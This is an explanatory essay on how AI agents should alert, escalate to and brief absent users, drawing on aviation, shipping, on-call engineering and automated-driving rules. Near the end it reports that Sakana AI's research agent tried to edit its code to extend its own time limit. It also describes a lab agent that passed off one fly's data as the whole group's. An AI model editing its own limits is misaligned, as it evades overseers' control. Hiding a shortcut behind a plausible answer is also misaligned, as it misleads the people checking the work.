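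Three more pilots happened to be in the cockpit, two of them for a training check. The five had more than 72,000 flying hours between them. One of the extra pilots went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw fuel leaking. The bureau thinks the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without them, but might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks.

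The crew also used their judgement about the procedures, deciding against transferring more fuel between tanks because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact. A checklist that is right for one fault can be wrong when there are several, and an agent's user will rarely know enough to notice this. If the suggested fix for one alert is to restart a failed job and the fix for another is to restore yesterday's files, the software should check whether doing both would destroy anything.

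Some of the most important information came from combining the alerts. The damage had disabled the slats and reduced the braking, and the aircraft was about 41 tonnes over its maximum landing weight. The crew had to put all of this into a separate calculation to find out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway, and they had some difficulty completing it. They stopped about 150 metres from the end. Similarly, someone whose agents have reported six errors may need to know whether the quarterly accounts will be ready by five o'clock, which he can't easily work out from the error messages.

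### Alarms when people are busiest

In 1995 Woods argued that alarms tend to come in clusters at the worst time. As Dorneich et al. (2012) summarise the argument, many poorly designed alarms distract people with conditions irrelevant to what they are doing, often when their workload is already high.

On Qantas 32, the messages poured in while the crew were levelling off, shutting down an engine and calling air traffic control. Cabin crew who had seen the damage tried to reach the captain and got no response. The airline sent a message about the failure reports it was receiving from the aircraft, and the pilots had time only to acknowledge it. One would expect alerts to arrive when the crew is busy, since the fault that triggers them also creates work.

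The flight is weaker support for the complaint about irrelevance. Airbus told the Australian Transport Safety Bureau that every message reflected a real condition, but some were of little use at the time. An advisory about low oil in engine 2 kept returning after the crew had shut that engine down. Fuel procedures they had already completed also reappeared because resetting a fuel computer had recalled them. Better merging could have removed some of these messages, but it probably could not have reduced the whole list to one alert. The common cause was flying metal, which had damaged systems that a map of normal dependencies would treat as separate.

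One well-handled flight suggests that a crew can manage a long list of alerts if the alerts are in a sensible order and the crew can make time to work through them. A single flight can't show how often alarms overwhelm people.

### Coming back to several agents

An agent's user may be busiest hours after the fault. Suppose the man with the late invoices now runs three agents and returns from lunch to thirty notices. Unlike the Qantas crew, who watched their messages arrive and knew which had come first, he sees them all at once and has forgotten some of what he asked the agents to do.

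If alerts are listed in order of arrival, the user has to diagnose the problem himself. It would be better to put any warnings at the top, followed by cautions grouped by cause and sorted by how long he has left to act. The digest of normal work can go below them.

The rule about interruption also needs adapting for agent interfaces, because the user's screen may contain approval prompts. If a new prompt appears under the cursor just as the user is about to click, they may approve something they haven't read. An urgent alert can cover a prompt the user is reading, but the prompt should reappear afterwards, still unanswered.

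Grouping alerts by cause requires software that monitors all three agents. Each agent has information only about its own failure, and the agents may describe their failures differently. For example, one alert may describe a failed sign-in and another an incomplete report. The software can match these alerts by account, error code and time.

### Twelve notices from one expired password

Suppose the password for his work email expired at 13:05. By the time he returns, the three agents have produced twelve notices:

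| Agent | Notices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | "Sign-in failed", followed by three failed retries | 4 |
| Invoices | "Reminder not sent", once for each of five customers | 5 |
| Calendar | "Could not read invitations" | 1 |
| Weekly report | "Could not collect replies" and "Report incomplete" | 2 |

The software can replace them with one caution:

> **Your work email password expired at 13:05.** As a result, five of 14 invoice reminders have not gone out, the weekly report is missing today's replies, and your calendar is missing new invitations. The agents have stopped trying to sign in, saved the five reminders as drafts, and are continuing with work that doesn't need email. You can sign in and either send the reminders after a new payment check or keep them as drafts.

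Most cockpit alerts have no close counterpart to the part about what the agents have already done, but this user needs it. Without it, he might send the five reminders himself and then find that the agent had sent them too. The choice is there because fixing the password shouldn't automatically release messages that have been waiting for two hours, since one of the five customers may have paid in the meantime.

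### When one explanation hides a second fault

Merging alerts means diagnosing a shared cause, and the diagnosis may be wrong. Suppose one of the five reminders failed because the customer's address contained a typo, but the software attributes all five failures to the password. The user signs in, the caution disappears, and he assumes all five reminders were sent.

Even good software can fairly often group a notice with others it doesn't belong with. If it is right 99% of the time about whether a notice belongs to the group, and its errors are independent, a group of twelve has about an 11% chance of containing at least one that doesn't belong.

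The diagnosis of the main fault can also be wrong. If the mail server rejected the password without giving a reason, an attacker may have changed the password. A caution that the password has expired would then steer the user away from the more serious problem. Stanton (1994), drawing on work by Reason and Woods, notes that incidents often start in a familiar way but rarely develop predictably, and that the greatest concern is an incident that isn't what the operator thinks it is.

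On the Qantas flight, the visible damage was on the left, where the engines powered the green hydraulic system. Then an alert appeared for the yellow system, which was powered by the engines on the right, and those were still running. The alert didn't fit the visible damage, so the pilots questioned whether ECAM was working. They looked at the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed them, and decided to act on the messages as displayed. The alert was valid. Software that merged alerts on the assumption that all the damage was on the left might have hidden it.

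Several precautions reduce the risk for agents:

- The software should merge notices only when it has a specific reason to link them, such as the same account and the same error code. Happening at the same time is weak evidence.
- The merged alert should have the tier of its most urgent member, and the user should be able to open the original notices.
- If the cause is a guess, the text should make that clear, as in "The mail server rejected your password. It may have expired."
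- After the fix, the software should retry each failed step separately. Anything that still fails gets a new alert.

The last precaution would catch the mistyped address whether or not the software's first explanation was right.

### How much an alert should spell out

When several problems occur at once, shorter alerts leave more time for each problem. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested how well people understand alerts that leave something out. The 114 participants each watched a grid of 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any value that became critical. Each person did 20 scenes of about 17 seconds, with three or four problems per scene. A briefing beforehand covered either most of the problems or only a few.

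For 56 participants, a voice assistant named each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose, and only beeped once it ran out of speaking time. For the other 58, the assistant used a planning program that estimated what the listener already knew. It might shorten the alert to "battery low" for someone who had reason to expect trouble with drone 3, and use the time saved to report another problem.

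| | Full alerts in order | Planned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| After a briefing on few of the problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| After a briefing on most of them | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Late problems detected | 47.3% | 89.5% |

The difference after the fuller briefing was not statistically significant. Participants found the planned alerts no more demanding than the other assistant's alerts. They rated the assistant with planned alerts helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the other.

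Within the planned group, people resolved 95.3% of the shortened alerts and 97.9% of the full ones. Shortened alerts took 1.7 seconds to speak on average, and full ones took 2.8 seconds. People reached a correct answer about half a second sooner with the shortened alerts, although they needed longer to think after the voice stopped.

The 95.3% figure is somewhat inflated, because a shortened alert counted as resolved if the participant clicked any critical value it could refer to. If two batteries were low, clicking either one was enough. When a shortened alert could refer to two problems, participants found both 70% of the time.

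Short wording may also explain only part of the planned assistant's advantage. The planned assistant differed in which problems it mentioned as well as how it worded them. It mentioned 94.1% of the problems missing from the briefing, compared with 38.3% for the other assistant. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The experiment also gave the planner an accurate picture of what each person had been told, which a real product would have to estimate.

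The results for late problems are a good argument against chronological lists. The full alerts had used up their speaking time before the late problems arrived, so the assistant named none of the late problems. A user who reads a list of errors from the oldest down and stops halfway will also miss the newest, even if one of them is a leaked access key.

The study supports brief wording mainly when time is short and there is good reason to believe the user knows the context. Someone who has just asked an agent about his work email will understand "password expired". After two hours away, he may not remember which accounts the agents were using, and he is reading at his own pace. Leaving out "work email" would save him a fraction of a second but might lead him to reset the wrong password.

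## Reaching a user who is not watching

Even a clear, well-merged alert has no effect until somebody reads it. A warning is meant for someone who can respond at once, and an advisory for someone who will scan the display before long. A user who started an agent at half past ten and went to bed will do neither.

### When an alert is enough

On its own, an alert can prevent harm only if

time to respond + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

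The time to respond runs from the first sound until the user starts reading. When the user is absent, it is usually the longest part of the delay and the hardest to predict.

Suppose an agent will pay a supplier £6,000 in two minutes. The supplier's bank details changed yesterday, which can be a sign of fraud, and the bank can't recall the money after it is sent. The user usually takes 20 minutes to answer a notification. He then needs three minutes to compare the new details with an old invoice and one minute to cancel, for a total of 24 minutes. A louder sound won't get him to respond in time, so the software has to hold the payment. He then has until the day the bill is due to check the details and cancel if necessary.

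Sometimes the bill is also due in two minutes. Waiting then has a price, perhaps a £40 late fee, and holding the payment is worthwhile if

chance that the payment is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of waiting

With £6,000 at stake, the chance only has to exceed 0.67%. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, but most people would say that new bank details on a large bill carry a risk well above 0.67%. For a £50 bill the chance would have to exceed 80%, so the agent should probably just pay.

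Reply times also vary a lot around the 20-minute figure. If replies arrive at random and take 20 minutes on average, only about 10% come within two minutes, and 5% take longer than an hour. A designer should therefore run the test with a slow reply, which for a sleeping user means the whole night.

When the test fails, the agent has to wait or enter a safe state, where the harm won't grow while it waits for a person. Ships, websites and self-driving cars all have to deal with people who may not respond, and they differ mainly in how good their safe states are.

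### Ships with nobody in the engine room

Many ships run for long periods with nobody in the engine room, while the engineers work elsewhere or sleep in their cabins. New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* of 1989 required an alarm to sound in the machinery control room and to be connected to the engineers' public rooms and cabins. A selector switch determined which cabins received it, but at least one cabin always had to be connected. The officer on the bridge got a separate alarm for anything that needed his attention.

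If nobody attended to the alarm "locally" within a limited time, the system set off the engineers' alarm, a general call for help. "Locally" presumably meant at the machinery, so an engineer who heard the alarm and went back to sleep would not have stopped the escalation. Phone users, by contrast, can often dismiss a notification with one tap on the lock screen. An agent's alert could go quiet when the user taps it but keep its escalation timer running until he opens the problem and chooses what to do.

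The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, addressed where alarms should sound in its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971). The document recommends a fire alarm that a responsible engineer and people on the bridge will notice. In port, when the bridge is empty, the alarm should sound in the cargo control room or wherever else an officer is on duty. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, by contrast, sat in an inbox for public tip-offs.

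An engine that loses its oil pressure can destroy itself before anybody gets down the stairs, even if an engineer responds promptly, so the machinery needs a way to shut it down first. The alarm then brings somebody to repair the stopped engine. *Alarms and safeguards for auxiliary reciprocating internal combustion engines driving generators* (2018), published by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical standards for ships, lists the alarms and accompanying safeguards for generator engines in unattended spaces.

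But stopping an engine isn't always safe for the ship. A vessel that loses power in open sea can usually drift for a while, but in a narrow channel it may run aground. The Government of Canada's *Marine Personnel Regulations* (2023) allow the crew of a properly equipped vessel to leave the engine room unattended if somebody inspects the remote control and monitoring systems at least once a year. This permission doesn't apply to vessels of 500 gross tonnage or more while they are manoeuvring or in a narrow channel.

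This is a good rule for agents too. If software can't interrupt a job safely, the agent shouldn't start that job while its user is asleep. For example, it can prepare a database transfer overnight and run it in the morning.

People in the shipping industry still argue about the difference between watched and unwatched spaces. The Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST), a professional body, told an IMO meeting that the rules for bridge alerts suit engine rooms poorly. IMarEST (2026) points out that the bridge rules are written for a space where somebody is always present, while engineers come and go and have to diagnose faults that spread between machines. According to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*, the institute wants separate performance standards for engine-room alarms.

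That is a professional body's argument rather than a finding, but it resembles the difference between a pilot and an agent's user. A ship's bridge may also be unattended, so its watch alarm has second and third stages that sound in other parts of the ship.

### Engineers on call

Companies that run large websites also need to reach people at night. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* divides the output of monitoring software into pages, tickets and logs. A page alerts an engineer who must act now. A ticket is for work that can wait, possibly for days. Nobody has to read a log unless they are investigating something.

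The engineer on call knows how quickly to respond to a page, typically within 5 minutes for services that customers use directly and within 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Many teams also have a second engineer, who is paged if the first one misses it.

Under these arrangements, the response time in the test is one that people have agreed to, not a guess. The engineer has accepted the shift, kept a laptop nearby and learned the system. An agent's user has usually made no such agreement, and his emergency contact may not know she has been given that role. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be explicitly assigned, and that the overseer needs both the understanding to see when to intervene and the control to do it. A business partner who can't sign in to the account lacks that control.

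Adding a second contact makes a timely answer more likely. If each of two people has an 80% chance of answering in time, and those chances are independent, at least one will answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is lower because the same circumstances can keep both from answering, such as an alert at three in the morning, when both are probably asleep.

Escalation also doesn't fix the fault. If no engineer answers, a broken website stays broken unless separate software can restart it or restore the previous version. Similarly, agent developers who add a second and third notification may think they have dealt with the absent user, even though the agent can still carry on.

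### A car that stops by itself

The clearest rules for what a machine should do when nobody answers come from automated driving. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and control their speed within a motorway lane without continuous attention from the driver. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to it. When the car needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand":

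| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and suspends films and other entertainment on its screens |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the demand stronger and adds vibration if it wasn't already there |
| From 10 seconds | Begins to stop if the driver has not taken over, with the hazard lights on |
| After stopping | Stays put until somebody gives a manual input |

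The car normally keeps driving while it waits, but it may begin to stop immediately if there is a severe failure. After an automatic stop, the driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

The driver can't dismiss the demand, which ends only when he takes over or the car starts its stopping manoeuvre. Putting a hand on the wheel is not enough, since the system must also confirm that he is attentive, for example because he is looking at the road. Eye tracking would be excessive for approving an invoice, but a prompt could apply a milder check by making the user pick the correct supplier from two names before it releases a payment.

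For events known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation applies the response-time test on the assumption that nobody will answer, so the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the intended maximum, takes another 163 metres. The demand must therefore begin at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway, and earlier if the car brakes more gently.

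An agent can plan backwards in the same way. If a discount expires at midnight and placing the order takes ten minutes, the agent should ask the user well before 23:50. It should also have decided by then whether to order or let the discount lapse if the user doesn't reply.

The car also checks in advance that the driver is available to take over. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt triggers a demand. Otherwise, the system looks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it issues the demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go unnoticed for half a minute. Nearly a minute could pass before the car begins to stop, a delay that is tolerable only because the car can drive itself throughout.

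Checking whether the user is available is less demanding than watch mode. Before an agent starts a step that will need a quick decision, it can ask, "Are you there for the next ten minutes?" If there is no answer, it does something else first.

Stopping a car is only relatively safe, because a stationary car in a fast lane may cause a crash. The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder. It allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre to get there. A developer could apply the same principle, that greater freedom requires a better way to stop, by letting an agent work unattended on live customer records only if the software can restore them.

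The ten seconds are a legal minimum and don't prove that drivers can understand a traffic situation in that time. They also suit someone sitting in the car. A user in bed needs a longer limit, a safer default, or both.

### Waking a pilot

Aviation has also examined the problem of an absent user. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would control an airliner in cruise while the other slept. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so if the pilot at the controls falls ill, somebody has to wake the other one.

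EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as using the toilet. The conclusion does not show that such flights would be unsafe. Equivalent safety was hard to demonstrate partly because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to help.

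*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) distinguishes a pilot's recovery from sleep from the briefing on what they missed. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes on some flights. Afterwards the pilot should have 20 minutes to recover before taking control, followed by a briefing. Under the new proposal the rest would last two hours or more, so there would be more to explain. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes.

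An emergency leaves less time for the resting pilot to wake up fully, and the pilot at the controls would have to brief them as well as deal with the fault. In simulator tests, crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. Many pilots also struggled to follow the fixed recovery period and thought it unrealistic, especially when the resting pilot was the captain.

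*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes one simulator experiment in more detail. Five crews flew an A320 simulator in the early morning. For three of them, the destination airport closed unexpectedly 67 minutes into the rest period, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire well after the rest had ended as planned.

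| Average time from the start of the fire | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

The crews were about equally quick at the urgent steps. The last row is less serious than it looks, because clearing the warning is not time-critical and one crew took 11 minutes to do it. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain had to do both jobs.

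The researchers ran no statistical tests because there were so few crews, and the result could easily have come out differently. Pilots also practise for engine fires more than for most other emergencies, while a user woken at 2 a.m. by a question about database permissions has no drill to follow. If an agent has to wake somebody, it should ask for something simple, such as permission to keep an account locked until morning.

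The captains were also reluctant to end their colleague's rest, although they quickly realised that the airport closure required it. Such reluctance is a reason to decide in advance which events justify calling someone, and to have software do it.

Detecting that a person can't respond remains difficult. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) write in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that sensors for monitoring incapacitation are unavailable or not reliable enough. Simons was also a subcontractor on the EASA project, so this is not a fully independent second opinion. An agent has much less information than a cockpit full of sensors. It can't tell whether a silent user is asleep, is busy or has lost his phone, and it should never take silence as consent.

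### What a returning user needs to know

A user who answers an alert just after waking up or coming back from a meeting may still be in no position to decide. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that timely intervention also depends on the user knowing what the agent can and can't do, observing enough of what it has done, and having real control over what it does next. They write that a pause button doesn't help somebody who can't tell when to press it.

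Showing the user everything doesn't solve this. The report describes five cooperating agents that had to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read them. In many cases, that would fail the response-time test before he had decided anything.

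Showing only the result is also risky because it can hide a faulty method. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. The researchers there don't watch the agents continuously. Like the user who comes back after lunch, they start a run and examine it afterwards. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, but it had measured a single fly and used that fly's data for the whole group. The fly happened to be close to average, so the shortcut was discovered only when the steps were reviewed.

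A better approach is to show the few facts that would reveal a serious mistake. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent classified the leg movements of a walking fly. The lead researcher first looked at a simple plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, he could tell that something had gone wrong without reading any code. This was only a first check, because the plot would still look reasonable if an error shifted every label by one video frame.

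For the supplier's payment, the equivalent is the old and new bank details side by side, with the source of the change. The user also needs the amount, the due date, what the agent has already paid and what will happen if he does nothing. The software should take these details from its own records, since Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanations can be incomplete or wrong.

The right amount of detail depends on the user. One suggestion is that an expert doing high-stakes work may need the full record of actions, while a novice may need automated alerts and a simple summary. The screen could start with the summary and let the user click any line to see the steps behind it.

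Their report is based on fieldwork, interviews and other people's research, and they didn't test such a screen. The scientists they observed knew their subject far better than most users know database administration. If anything, that strengthens the case for careful summaries, because even these experts at first accepted an answer that was based on one fly.

Sakana AI set a time limit on each experiment run by its research agent, The AI Scientist. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Any timer that calls the user or stops the agent should therefore run in software the agent can't change.

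### What products promise when the user is away

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control". According to the announcement, which Passi and Singh quote, ChatGPT asks permission before "actions of consequence", and the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. These controls are useful to a user at the screen, but one who is asleep has only the promise that the agent will ask. That promise leaves open how long the agent waits for an answer and what it does in the meantime.

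Claude Code's auto mode is better suited to an absent user because it lets the agent work around most blocked actions by itself. The agent asks fewer questions and so has fewer chances to get stuck, but someone still has to answer any question it asks overnight.

Stopping to ask the user is also a poor default when waiting causes damage, as with a half-finished transfer or a leaked key. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. This applies to a user who is nominally in charge of an agent all night but whom the agent cannot reach.

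A product could avoid much of this by showing these settings before a long run: how it will contact the user, how long it will wait, whom it will try next and what it will do if nobody answers. The last setting matters most because it determines what happens when every attempt to reach someone fails.

### One night with an agent

Suppose the man with the late invoices now runs a small online shop. At 22:30 he asks an agent to pay the week's bills, send payment reminders, move 400 customer records to a new database and update the shop's public help page. He will sleep from 23:00 to 07:00. His business partner has agreed to be the second contact and can sign in to all the accounts.

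The software lets the database transfer run overnight only because it can reverse the transfer. It also has the user's permission to disable a leaked key without asking. The agent can't change any of the timers.

| Time | Event | Channel | Deadline | Escalation | Default until somebody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:40 | A supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent is about to pay it £6,000 | Morning list | Noon, when the bill is due | Call him at 09:00 and his partner at 10:00 | Hold this payment and pay the other bills |
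| 01:20 | The new database rejects all further records after 200 of 400 | Morning list | 08:00, when staff start work | Call him at 07:15 and his partner at 07:30 | Reverse the transfer and keep using the old database |
| 02:10 | The agent has published the key to the shop's payment account, and a stranger has used it | Phone call that overrides silent mode | Minutes | Call again at 02:13, then his partner at 02:16 | Disable the key, which stops card payments |
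| 04:30 | The monitor's heartbeat stops | Morning list | None while the agent is paused | Call him at 07:15 if the monitor is still down | Pause the agent and restart the monitor |
| 05:50 | The agent has spent 80% of its budget | Morning digest | When the budget runs out | None | Finish the current reminder, then stop at the limit |

The held payment is the easiest case because the bill isn't due until noon. He has five hours after waking to check it, and the agent can continue with all its other work in the meantime.

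The failed transfer is harder because pausing would leave half the customers in each database. Staff arriving at 08:00 might look for an order in the wrong one, or enter it twice. Reversing the transfer avoids this, but he will have to start again from the beginning once somebody has fixed the new database. If customers had placed orders during the transfer, the software would have to copy those orders back before deleting anything.

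Only the leaked key is worth a phone call. The software disables it at 02:11, which stops further use but can't undo what the stranger has already done. The user has left his phone in the kitchen and misses two calls. At 02:16 his partner answers and hears that the key leaked, that it no longer works and that the shop can't take card payments. She can deal with it now or leave the shop closed until morning.

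She chooses to deal with it, so the software stops calling him and marks the problem as hers. That way he won't start fixing it too if he wakes up. If she hadn't opened the account within ten minutes, the calls would have started again, in case she had fallen back asleep. She finds that the stranger viewed twelve orders, and she creates a new key. The shop is running again at 02:50, after 39 minutes without card payments.

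If nobody had answered, the shop would have stayed closed to card customers until he woke up, nearly five hours after the software disabled the key. If the shop takes £30 an hour at night, it would have lost about £145 in sales. He might reasonably accept that loss to avoid ever leaving a stolen key active, but a shop with thousands of customers at night might pay for somebody to be on call instead.

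The monitor restarts at 04:36. The software has it check the last few actions before the agent continues, so the interruption delays the agent by a little more than six minutes.

At 07:05 he opens his laptop. The key, which his partner has replaced, is at the top of the screen, with a question about whether to contact the twelve customers. The supplier's payment and the reversed transfer are below it, followed by the budget and then a list of the bills paid and reminders sent. He calls the supplier on the number from an old invoice and confirms that it has changed banks. He approves the payment at 07:20, well before it is due.
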